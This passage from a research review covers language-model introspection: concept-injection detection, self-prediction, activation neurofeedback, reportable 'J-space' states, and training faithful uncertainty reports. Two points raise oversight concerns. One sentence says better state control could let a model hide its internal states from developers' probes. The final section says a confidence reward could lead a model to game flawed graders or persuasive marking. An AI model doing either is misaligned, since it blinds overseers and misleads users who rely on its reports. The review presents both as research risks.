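Macar and colleagues checked this by intervening at each step. When they reset the leading gates to their normal level during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed activity into trials without an injection made the model report one up to 25% of the time. Turning off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. Blocking the features that most directly favoured "yes" barely changed detection, which is further evidence that injections don't simply push the model towards "yes".

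The circuit also explains why detection and identification come apart, since identification relies mostly on other, later layers.

Developers did not build this circuit deliberately. In the base version of Gemma, which has had no post-training, the main gate responds much more weakly, and the model reports an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there is one. To find when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. After training on example conversations, it still gave many false alarms. It could first tell trials with an injection from trials without one after *direct preference optimization*, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

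They then ran their own training on the version from before that stage:

| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| On pairs, favouring the preferred answer | +14 points |
| On pairs with the preferences shuffled | +1 point |
| On the preferred answers alone | −14 points |
| On pairs, favouring the rejected answer | −22 points |

Training on any one of the dataset's subject areas produced the ability to some extent, so the comparison between answers seems to matter more than their subject. The models are therefore unlikely to have just memorised suitable replies to questions about injected thoughts.

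A less flattering explanation also fits many of these numbers. Preference training may have taught the model to say "no" to odd questions about itself, and an injection may disrupt that habit and bring back its earlier answers. Gemma's detection rate of 39% is close to the rate at which its base version says "yes" indiscriminately. But if any disruption were enough, random vectors should work as well as concepts. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiments on Qwen, random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 21 points for concepts, so the disruption would have to be quite selective.

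Removing the habit directly also improves detection. Macar and colleagues deleted the direction in Gemma's hidden states that makes it refuse requests. Detection of fairly weak injections rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7%. They also trained a single fixed vector and added it to the model, which raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. The model evidently had far more information about injections than its ordinary answers showed.

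### Training models to detect injections

Developers can also train models for the task directly. According to *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a trained model with 7 billion parameters detected concepts it had not been trained on almost as well as those it had. Macar and colleagues cite a study by Rivera and Africa in which a trained model detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts, with no false alarms, and named 71% of the concepts.

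Training can make a model score far higher than Claude at detecting and naming injected concepts, but the skill may be narrow. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model to detect injections with 100% accuracy and name the concept with 84% accuracy. Training on detection alone did little to improve identification, and neither detection nor identification training did much to improve the model's ability to control concepts in its own hidden states. If the training had improved a general capacity for self-monitoring, we would expect the gains to carry over more. It seems instead to have made the model very good at detecting injected vectors.

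### Access without a monitor?

Concept injection provides some of the clearest evidence that a language model can have privileged access to its states. In Pearson-Vogel's version, the whole conversation up to the answer is identical with and without the injection, so an outsider reading it can only guess whether a concept was injected. In Lindsey's version, Opus 4.1 claimed to detect a thought before it had written anything that could reveal the injection. Neither result has the weakness of the Delegate Game, which depended on a list of surface cues that may be incomplete.

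The access is less impressive by the stricter standard of Song and colleagues, because a researcher who could read the hidden states could probably find an injected vector with a simple probe. But for a user who sees only the text, the model's report contains information that no other model could provide.

It is much less clear that the model represents its own state as a state. Someone who hears a dog bark in a library notices that something is out of place, but her thought is about the library and the dog, not about her hearing. A model could likewise register that bread doesn't belong in the conversation, and answer "yes" to a question about injected thoughts, without representing anything about its own processing. Lindsey made this kind of self-representation one of the criteria for introspective awareness, and says that the experiments don't demonstrate it directly. Pearson-Vogel and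 colleagues say that none of their results requires it.

Macar and colleagues ruled out the size of the vector as an explanation, and the circuit they found is more complicated than the size detector that Singh and colleagues imagined. But that circuit, a large set of topic detectors that switch off a default "no", could still be entirely first-order.

Researchers could test this in Gemma because they know where its gates are and that it mistakes obsessive prompts for injections. If these prompts suppress the same gates that injections do, the circuit probably responds to any unusually prominent concept, whatever the cause. If they don't, something in the model distinguishes concepts that came from the text from those that didn't. It would be even better to find that a model uses its detection, for example by rechecking an answer it gave during an injection.

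As for generality, the ability is uneven even within this one task. At the same layer and strength, Gemma detected 97% of injections of "trees" but none of "monuments". The prompt that helped one model ruined another's performance, and training on the task improved little else. Models also never encounter injection in ordinary use, and it is unknown whether the gates respond to anything that goes wrong during ordinary use, such as the model guessing a date it never learned.

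## Can models report and regulate the states they have in ordinary use?

A model that detects an injected concept may still be unable to report the states it has in ordinary use. In concept injection, researchers add a strong vector, unrelated to the conversation, to the model's hidden states, and the prompt usually tells the model to watch for it. Ordinary states, such as a half-learned date or a leaning towards one answer, arise from the conversation and fit into it, which may make them harder to notice. Lindsey warns in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that it is unclear how the injection results carry over to natural conditions.

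Conversely, a model that never detects an injection might still describe its ordinary states well, because training exposed it to those states but never to injections.

Ordinary states are harder to study because researchers did not set them, so they need another way to find out what a correct report would be. Some compare the model's report with what it then does. Others first train a known preference into the model, or measure its hidden states and test whether it can report what they measured.

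### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a question might give the start of a sentence and ask what the second character of the model's continuation would be. They then had the model continue the sentence to find the right answer. They did not allow written reasoning when the model made its prediction, so it could not write the continuation first and read off the character.

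Without special training, models did little better than a rule that always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on new kinds of prompt:

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
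|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, so ability alone can't explain why Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o predicted it. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how it behaved on other prompts too, but the training included no questions about its new behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, it predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its predictions therefore depended partly on how it currently worked, not just on facts it had memorised about itself.

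Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out the requested property. That would explain why it failed when the answer was long, such as when it had to predict the sentiment of a film review it would write or the name of the main character in a story it would write. Such simulation need not involve any second-order representation.

The advantage also disappeared on the more practical question of whether hints or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would influence the model's answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

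Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that two models with different training may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself, without any introspection. For a fairer test, they compared each of 21 open models with others whose knowledge was nearly identical. The grammar tests used pairs of sentences, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The researchers measured which sentence a model gave the higher probability, then asked it which was grammatical. The replies were mostly right, but a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

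The two studies are compatible, because Binder's models were trained to predict their own behavior and Song's were not. A model without that training may answer a question about grammar from what it has read about grammar. Song's comparison is also demanding, because when two models agree about nearly every sentence, few cases remain in which private knowledge could make a difference.

### Reporting learned preferences

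Another approach is to train a model to have preferences it could not have read about. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using random weights for features such as price. The models later reported these weights fairly accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from what people usually want.

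Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report their weights more accurately. The improvement carried over to other decisions, including ones the researchers had not taught the models how to make. This is encouraging because the preferences behind those decisions were the models' own.

But Singh and colleagues point out that Plunkett's group accepts that a model might report stored knowledge about itself without monitoring the decision as it happens. Flavell would call this metacognitive knowledge, like the student's belief that she is poor at diagrams. Researchers could distinguish monitoring from stored knowledge by steering the model to give more weight to price in a single decision. A model that monitors its decision should report the new weight, while one that relies on stored knowledge should report the old one.

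### Labelling one's own activations

In a neurofeedback experiment, a person watches a live measure of her brain activity and learns to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. They recorded a model's hidden states as it read sentences, such as descriptions of kind and cruel actions, and measured each state along a chosen direction. Some directions came from a probe for moral content, and others were principal components, the directions along which hidden states vary most. They then labeled each sentence according to whether its value was high or low.

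Ji-An and colleagues then put labelled sentences in a prompt and asked the model to label a new one. The model had to infer the labelling rule from the examples. Models often succeeded, and did better on some directions than on others. The researchers concluded that models can monitor a limited part of their activations, which they call a "metacognitive space".

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, applied the method to competing beliefs. They might tell Llama 3 70B or Gemma 3 27B that according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then ask for the capital. To measure how strongly "Paris" figured in the model's reasoning, they copied each hidden state into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They defined the dominance of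 "Paris" as the share of these hidden states that made the model mention Paris.

This measure captured something that affects behaviour. When the researchers strengthened one of the two beliefs inside the model, it gave the corresponding answer in 67% to 85% of cases. They then sorted the dominance scores into three groups, showed the model 30 labelled examples, and asked it to assign new cases to the groups. Its accuracy was often well above chance.

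Singh and colleagues tested whether this required any access to hidden states. They trained simple classifiers on the model's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "New York". At this stage the network has not yet processed the words in context, so the classifiers had no information about the conflict between the two beliefs. They still did as well as the models or better:

| Task | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the better classifier |
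|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers may have had an advantage, because they learned from a selection of 450 examples and the models were given only 30. But the names clearly contain enough information to produce the original results. Singh and colleagues suspect that this information comes from something as simple as how common each name is.

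Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in Ji-An's experiment. For the first principal component, classifiers that saw only the input matched or beat Llama 3.1 8B. They also shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, which produced an arbitrary direction in the hidden states. A model with full access to those states could still have reported this direction, but the tested model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label.

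These controls remove the evidence for privileged access, but they don't show that models lack it. A person can say she is hungry without being able to report the activity of an arbitrary group of her neurons. A model might likewise have access to some of its meaningful states but not to its activations along an arbitrary direction.

### Disowning a word

Lindsey tested whether Claude can recognize words in its reply that it didn't write. This kind of self-monitoring can arise in ordinary conversations, because a user can write part of the model's reply. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude typically called it an accident.

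An outsider could have said the same, since "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. Lindsey therefore repeated the test after adding a vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the sentence, before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then denied intending the word less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting an unrelated word had a weaker effect, and injecting "bread" only after the forced reply had no similar effect.

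Claude's judgment therefore depends partly on its earlier hidden states, not only on the transcript. This test is closer to ordinary use than the usual injection test, because the prompt doesn't mention injected thoughts and Claude also disowns words when nobody has injected anything. What Claude checks is less clear. It may look up what it had been about to say, or work out afresh what it would have said. A simpler possibility is that the vector makes bread seem relevant to the sentence, so the word no longer looks out of place, in which case Claude would be making a first-order judgment about words.

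The effect was strongest just over halfway through the network, whereas Opus 4.1 detected injected thoughts best about two thirds of the way through, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey also tested whether models could control their hidden states. Nine Claude models had to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey measured how closely the hidden states matched the vector for that word as the model wrote. In every model, the match was closer than for other words, and closer than when Lindsey told the model not to think about the word. In most models, the hidden states still matched the word to some extent even when the model was told not to think about it.

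Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. When the prompt only mentioned the thought, the difference between "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" was much smaller or absent. In Opus 4.1, the trace of the word faded before the final layer and so had almost no effect on what the model wrote. In the oldest models, it lasted through the final layer, which suggests a tendency to write the word.

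This is a kind of control, but it doesn't require monitoring, because an instruction can change a model's hidden states without the model detecting whether the change succeeded. Lindsey accepts that the ability may not involve introspective awareness.

### Raising a score with a fixed sentence

Neurofeedback could give a model the missing information about how well its attempt is going. Ji-An and colleagues tested control as well as labelling. For the control test, they asked models to imitate sentences with a particular label, but a model could succeed just by writing a kind sentence. In one version, they replaced the model's reply with a fixed sentence. Aoki and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because the hidden states could still reflect the kind sentence the model was planning to write.

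In September 2026 Aoki and colleagues published a stricter test of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen3 8B and 32B. They told each model to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score between 0 and 100. They did not tell the model that the score came from a probe of its hidden states, such as a probe for positive sentiment. In some sessions a more positive state raised the score, in others it lowered the score, and in the rest the scores were random. Because the sentence stayed the same, the model could not raise the score by choosing different words.

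In the middle layer, the probe's reading for sentiment rose over the session whichever state the researchers rewarded, and even when the scores were random. Across all models, layers and datasets, 45 of 120 tests found a significant difference in the expected direction. Half of the tests measured hidden states, and half measured how the model itself classified the sentence. Every effect was small, and Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models did not show reliable control.

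Still, 45 significant results is far more than chance would produce. One explanation that doesn't involve control is that a high score reads like praise. When the researchers rewarded a positive state, a positive reading would produce a high score, which might make the next reading more positive. That would fit with 24 of the 45 results coming from the sentiment dataset.

In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by using 42 scores, most of which had no obvious meaning. They asked models to raise or lower each score and compared the results with sessions in which the scores were random.

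In the first experiment, models could write any sentences they liked. After 20 turns, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own scores by an average of 24 points, on a scale where 98% of ordinary sentences fall within a range of 100 points. Qwen3.5 27B had moved its own by 11 points. But both models could move other models' scores by similar amounts by writing sentences for those models. They had apparently learned from the feedback which sentences moved the scores, and a model can do that without access to its own hidden states.

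In the second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues kept the sentence fixed. After 30 turns, Qwen3.5 27B had the largest gap between its score when trying to raise it and its score when trying to lower it, at 1.8 points. The gap was 1.1 points for Qwen3.6 27B and 0.4 for Gemma 4 31B. For the other seven models, it was within 0.2 points of zero. Telling the Qwen models how the score worked made no difference.

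A different choice of words can't explain these effects, so they are the best evidence so far that feedback can lead a model to process the same sentence differently. But the effects are tiny, and Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that random scores affect a model differently when it is trying to raise a score than when it is trying to lower one. More reliable control would also be a risk for oversight, because a model that could regulate its internal states might hide them from developers' probes.

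### States that a model can put into words

The experiments so far each started with a state that the researchers had chosen. In July 2026 a group at Anthropic asked instead which of a model's states it can report at all. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change to the hidden state at layer k would affect the final hidden state, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts:

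Jₖ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₖ

Multiplying a hidden state by Jₖ and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts picks out what the model is generally ready to say, rather than what it is ready to say in only one context. Each word corresponds to a direction in the hidden states. Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues call this part the *J-space*.

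To test whether the J-space affects reports, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-space just before Claude answered. When they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude said "Rugby". This result alone is not surprising, because the method is designed to find directions that make a model say particular words.

In a more informative test, Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each one into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside contained only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was swapped at the same strength. This part was also much better at making Claude report an injected concept.

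The same directions take part in reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude must identify the animal, and "spider" appears in its J-space although the prompt doesn't contain the word. Replacing "spider" with "ant" there changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer on 70% of 50 similar questions. So if Claude said it had thought of a spider, it would be right about how it reached its answer, unlike Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers.

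Other processes run without the J-space. When Claude continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it has to track each line's length. No numbers appear in the J-space while it does this, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties doesn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear. Claude answered "46", and the same swap changed its answer to "65".

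A question can therefore bring information into a form that the model can report, while the process that first used the information continues separately. This helps self-report, because the model may be able to report more than it could just before the question. But the report and the behaviour then depend on different representations, so one can go wrong without the other.

The small size of the J-space may also explain why models failed to label arbitrary directions in Singh and colleagues' experiment. Most of an arbitrary direction would probably lie outside the part of the hidden states that a model can report.

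Even a false report may come from a real state. In one test, the researchers injected no thought into Claude but made it begin its reply by claiming to have detected one. Claude was most likely to name an elephant, and "elephant" had already appeared in its J-space as it read the prompt. Qwen's "apple" could have a similar origin.

These experiments are better evidence that a model's reports are connected to its reasoning than that it has privileged access to its own states, because an outsider can also work out that the animal is a spider or count the characters in a line. The method is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists them without showing how they are related. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, can't predict which tasks will use the J-space, and don't know what brings a state into it.

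It is also unclear whether the J-space contains second-order representations. A state that represents a spider is about the spider, not about the model's own states, even if the model can report it. Some cases are more suggestive. When the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, its J-space contained "orange", "thinking" and "focused". When Claude failed to suppress a thought, "damn" appeared. These words could help represent how Claude's processing was going, or they could be words that commonly accompany such instructions and failures. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether J-space states are higher-order or only first-order states that are easier for the model to use.

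## Which criteria matter for honest reports of uncertainty?

When a chatbot gives the year of a treaty, a report of uncertainty can help the reader decide whether to look the year up. She may not care which of its own hidden states the model can describe. The report can match how often the model is right, which is calibration in the usual sense, or it can match the model's internal uncertainty, which researchers call *faithful calibration*, or faithfulness.

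How consistently a model gives an answer can differ from how often that answer is right. Suppose researchers ask a model for the dates of many historical events, ten times each. It typically gives its most common answer six times and various other dates the other four times, so by this measure it is 60% sure. But its most common answer is right for 90% of the events. Should it report 60% or 90% confidence?

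A reader who wants to know how likely the date is to be right will check many answers unnecessarily if the model reports "60%", but "90%" is wrong if she wants to know whether the model would give the same answer tomorrow. Honesty alone doesn't settle which number to report, because an honest report depends on what the speaker believes. A student who wavers between two dates, but knows from past tests that her first instinct is nearly always right, can honestly say that she is 90% sure. A model that had learned its own record could do the same, but one with no information about its record could report only its wavering.

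The reverse case is more dangerous. In the experiments by Yax and colleagues, some models gave the same wrong answer every time, and such a model would be reporting faithfully if it said "100%".

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model's reports of uncertainty should be faithful, meaning that they match its internal confidence. In the studies they review, confidence separated right from wrong factual answers with an area under the curve of about 0.70 to 0.85, and they doubt that models have the information to do much better. Faithfulness doesn't require that information. A model only has to detect that its confidence is 0.6 and put this into words, whether or not it is right 60% of the time. Confident errors would remain as "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can remove.

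Reporting how often it would repeat an answer can be difficult for a model, because the frequency depends on many runs and a single run contains no record of the others. For a one-word answer, the token probabilities come close to giving this frequency. But when a model reasons at length, each run can take a different route, so the model would have to predict which answers the other runs would reach.

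### How models word their confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced a way to measure faithfulness. They took a model's answer to a factual question, sampled 20 more answers, and defined the model's confidence as the share that did not contradict the first. Another model then rated the answer's *decisiveness*, the probability that a reader would give to the claim from the wording alone. The score is

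faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

A flat statement has a decisiveness of 1, so it scores 0.6 if the model is 60% confident. The average gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. Versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they did not hedge at all. When told to hedge if unsure, they scored 0.70 at best, and their hedges had little to do with their confidence.

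The formula compares decisiveness, a reader's estimate of how likely the claim is to be true, with confidence, which is how often the model would repeat the claim. In the history example, a perfectly faithful model would lead readers to give each date a 60% chance of being right, even though 90% of the dates are right.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 models on ten datasets and found average scores of 0.36 to 0.54 without special prompts. They then wrote prompts that described the model as very good at judging its own confidence and included examples of hedging. On PopQA, a question set with many obscure subjects, these prompts raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Prompts with the hedging examples but no mention of metacognition reached 0.69, so about two thirds of the gain came from the examples.

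Liu and colleagues also tried three methods for improving calibration in the usual sense, and two of them sharply reduced faithfulness. One lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.13. This is some evidence that calibration and faithfulness conflict, but the size of the drop is suspect, because the score can't fall below 0.25 if each answer makes a single claim and the answers cover every level of confidence. The lowest scores may therefore partly reflect levels of confidence at which the model gave no answers.

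In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) used a revised score that avoids this problem. They estimated reasoning models' internal confidence in three ways: from hidden states, from token probabilities and by resampling individual reasoning steps. On a set of very hard expert questions, QwQ-32B's average internal confidence was 82%, 61% or 70%, depending on the method. Its wording suggested about 55% confidence, and it got 11% of the questions right.

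These figures are averages over steps, so they may differ from the success rate of the final answers, and the figure from token probabilities depends on a scale the researchers chose. Still, a report can't be faithful to a single internal confidence level if reasonable ways of measuring it disagree by 20 points. Gani and colleagues also found that training a model to reason did not by itself make its wording more faithful.

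A reader could get used to a model that used "probably" in an unusual sense, as long as the sense stayed the same. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 datasets. They averaged each model's internal confidence when it used a given hedging phrase on one dataset, then used that average to estimate its confidence in new sentences with the same phrase. For GPT-5, the estimates were off by 11 points on the same dataset and by 26 points on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose only from 8 to 12 points, but its phrases all stood for nearly the same confidence, so a reader could learn little from them.

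### What readers take from the wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read answers and explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each answer was right. With the models' usual explanations, people tended to overestimate the accuracy of the answers. They were also barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the curve of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities, which participants could not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same answers.

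In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and varied the length of the explanations. People trusted an answer more when it sounded surer. They also trusted it more when the explanation was longer, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's token probabilities, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. People's estimates were then better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. People did not get better at answering the questions themselves, probably because few had the expertise to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one, though in ordinary use they could have looked it up.

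The researchers told the models in this experiment how sure to sound, so the models were not reporting uncertainty they had detected by monitoring themselves. The wording still helped readers because it carried information about the answer.

### Rewarding the right number

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately. They need a reward that the model can't increase by exaggerating or by hedging everything. A *proper scoring rule* is a score that is best, on average, when the stated probability equals the true one. The squared error behind the Brier score is an example. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports q. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so on average it is

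p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report affects only the first term, which falls to its minimum of zero when q = p. In the history example, p is 0.9, so a report of 90% has an expected error of 0.09 and a report of 60% has an expected error of 0.18. The rule therefore trains the model towards reporting 90%. A developer who preferred 60% could keep the rule but score the report by whether a second attempt at the question gave the same answer.

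The rule also rewards a model for monitoring individual answers. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 50% chance. If it reports 70% every time, it is perfectly calibrated and its expected error is 0.21. If it can distinguish the two groups and reports 90% for the first and 50% for the second, its expected error falls to 0.17.

Used alone, however, this reward has a loophole. A model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting 0%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

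reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the model reports q = p, its expected reward is p², so its best choice is the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't work here because its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. Under that score, a model with a 50% chance of being right would get a higher average reward by writing nonsense and reporting 0%.

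Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both of those paragraphs from many of the questions. They then tested it on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for right answers only, and trained a separate classifier and a linear probe to predict when that second model was right:

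| Source of the confidence | Calibration error, training task | Calibration error, new tasks | Area under the curve, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rewarded only for right answers | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Model also rewarded for its stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Rewarding confidence barely reduced the model's accuracy, and on new tasks it more than halved the calibration error. But the remaining error averaged 21 points, which is still large for someone who relies on the model's stated confidence. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence in answers that contradicted each other also tended to add up to more than 100%.

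### Rewarding faithfulness

Other researchers train models to express uncertainty that matches their internal confidence. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, added hedges to a model's own sampled answers and trained the model on them, aiming to change how it expresses uncertainty without changing which answers it gives. Yona and colleagues point out that the model changes during training, so a fixed example may teach it to say "I'm not sure" about something it now knows.

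Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, avoid this by measuring the model's internal confidence afresh as training goes on. The model states a confidence for each sentence it writes, and earns more when these numbers match how consistently it makes the same claims across samples. It also estimates how faithful its numbers were. The researchers score this estimate with the squared error again:

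Z = 1 − (estimated faithfulness − measured faithfulness)²

If an answer is more faithful than average, its advantage in faithfulness is multiplied by 1 + Z, so an accurate self-assessment can double the answer's effect on training.

Training on 2,000 PopQA questions raised average faithfulness across ten datasets, including PopQA, from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. With the method of Eikema and colleagues, the same models reached 0.66 and 0.67. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with metacognitive prompts.

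The bonus for self-assessment mattered more for Qwen than for Llama. Without it, Llama still reached 0.77, while Qwen reached 0.75 on PopQA but averaged only 0.51 across the ten datasets. Qwen had therefore learned to report faithfully mainly on questions like those in training. Learning to assess its own reports may have helped it report faithfully on other subjects too.

Llama's results also show the gap between the two targets. When the researchers added the bonus, Llama reported its internal confidence more faithfully (its faithfulness score improved from 0.77 to 0.84), but that confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right (its Brier score worsened from 0.20 to 0.26).

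### What an honest report requires

Monitoring is essential for someone deciding whether to check an answer, because a typical figure for each kind of question doesn't help them choose which of two similar answers to look up.

Generality matters just as much. People ask a model about subjects that its developers never tested, and they can't tell from the screen when its stated confidence is no longer reliable. A student who switches from history homework to algebra has no reason to read "80%" differently, even if the model's confidence is informative only in history.

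The only control an honest report requires is that the model's uncertainty affects what it says about that uncertainty. A model that says it is 55% sure and then doesn't check may be careless, but it has not misled anyone.

Second-order representation seems unnecessary, at least when the report is a single number. If "80%" means the same thing in every subject, the user loses nothing if the number comes from a spread of answer probabilities rather than from a state that represents the spread. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, readers benefited from wording that researchers, rather than the model, had matched to the model's probabilities.

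Whether a state is about the model's own processing may matter more when the user wants to know why the model is unsure. Yona and colleagues observe that a model may be uncertain because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks the knowledge, and that these call for different replies. The user should rephrase the question if it is ambiguous, and look elsewhere if the model lacks the knowledge. A state about the model's own processing would help it tell these cases apart, much as it would help it distinguish uncertainty about a die roll from uncertainty about a forgotten date. But a model could often recognise an ambiguous question from the wording alone.

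Privileged access determines whether self-report adds anything to an outside prediction. If a probe or a second model predicts errors equally well, the developer can show that prediction next to the answer instead of the model's own. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, self-report beat the classifier and the probe on new tasks, but the advantage may have come from extra reasoning, which another model could also do. The model had written an analysis of its own doubts before it gave a number, and the classifier had not. When the researchers told the model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on new tasks rose to 0.26, slightly worse than the classifier's 0.24.

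The comparison is also uneven because the classifier judged a different model's answers. In a mathematics version of the experiment, the classifier separated right from wrong answers better than the self-report did on the training tasks, by 0.78 to 0.67. The self-report caught up when the model had first practised on a few hundred examples of such analysis. A fairer test would train a second model with the same reward and let it write its own analysis of the first model's answers.

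Even if the second model did equally well, self-report would still be useful to people who only have chat access. They can't run a probe, but they can easily ask the model how confident it is. Privileged access is helpful but not necessary for these users, whereas a developer who can read the hidden states needs it as a reason to prefer the model's self-report to the probe's estimate.

### Unfamiliar questions and flawed graders

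A critic could reply that this is too lenient, because a number that doesn't come from real self-monitoring will fail when the questions change, or will drift towards whatever the grader rewards. Yona and colleagues share part of this worry. They warn that a model could learn a simple habit, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare.

The evidence partly supports the critic about unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues found that calibration error after their training was seven times as large on new tasks as on the training task. Yax and colleagues found that confidence based on the consistency of a model's answers carried over to new subjects better than a learned record of accuracy. But consistency is a first-order signal, so this result supports monitoring, not second-order representation.

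Self-monitoring does even less to fix flawed grading. In the reward formula, c is the grader's mark, which may differ from the truth. On the two-paragraph questions, the grader was a program that accepted an answer only if it matched the reference text exactly. A model that predicted the program would reject a correct answer because of its phrasing would get the highest reward by reporting low confidence. If human raters tended to mark persuasive answers as right, the same formula would train the model to predict how persuasive its answers were. A model with excellent self-knowledge might learn this faster. Developers have to improve the marking and test the reports with a grader not used in training.

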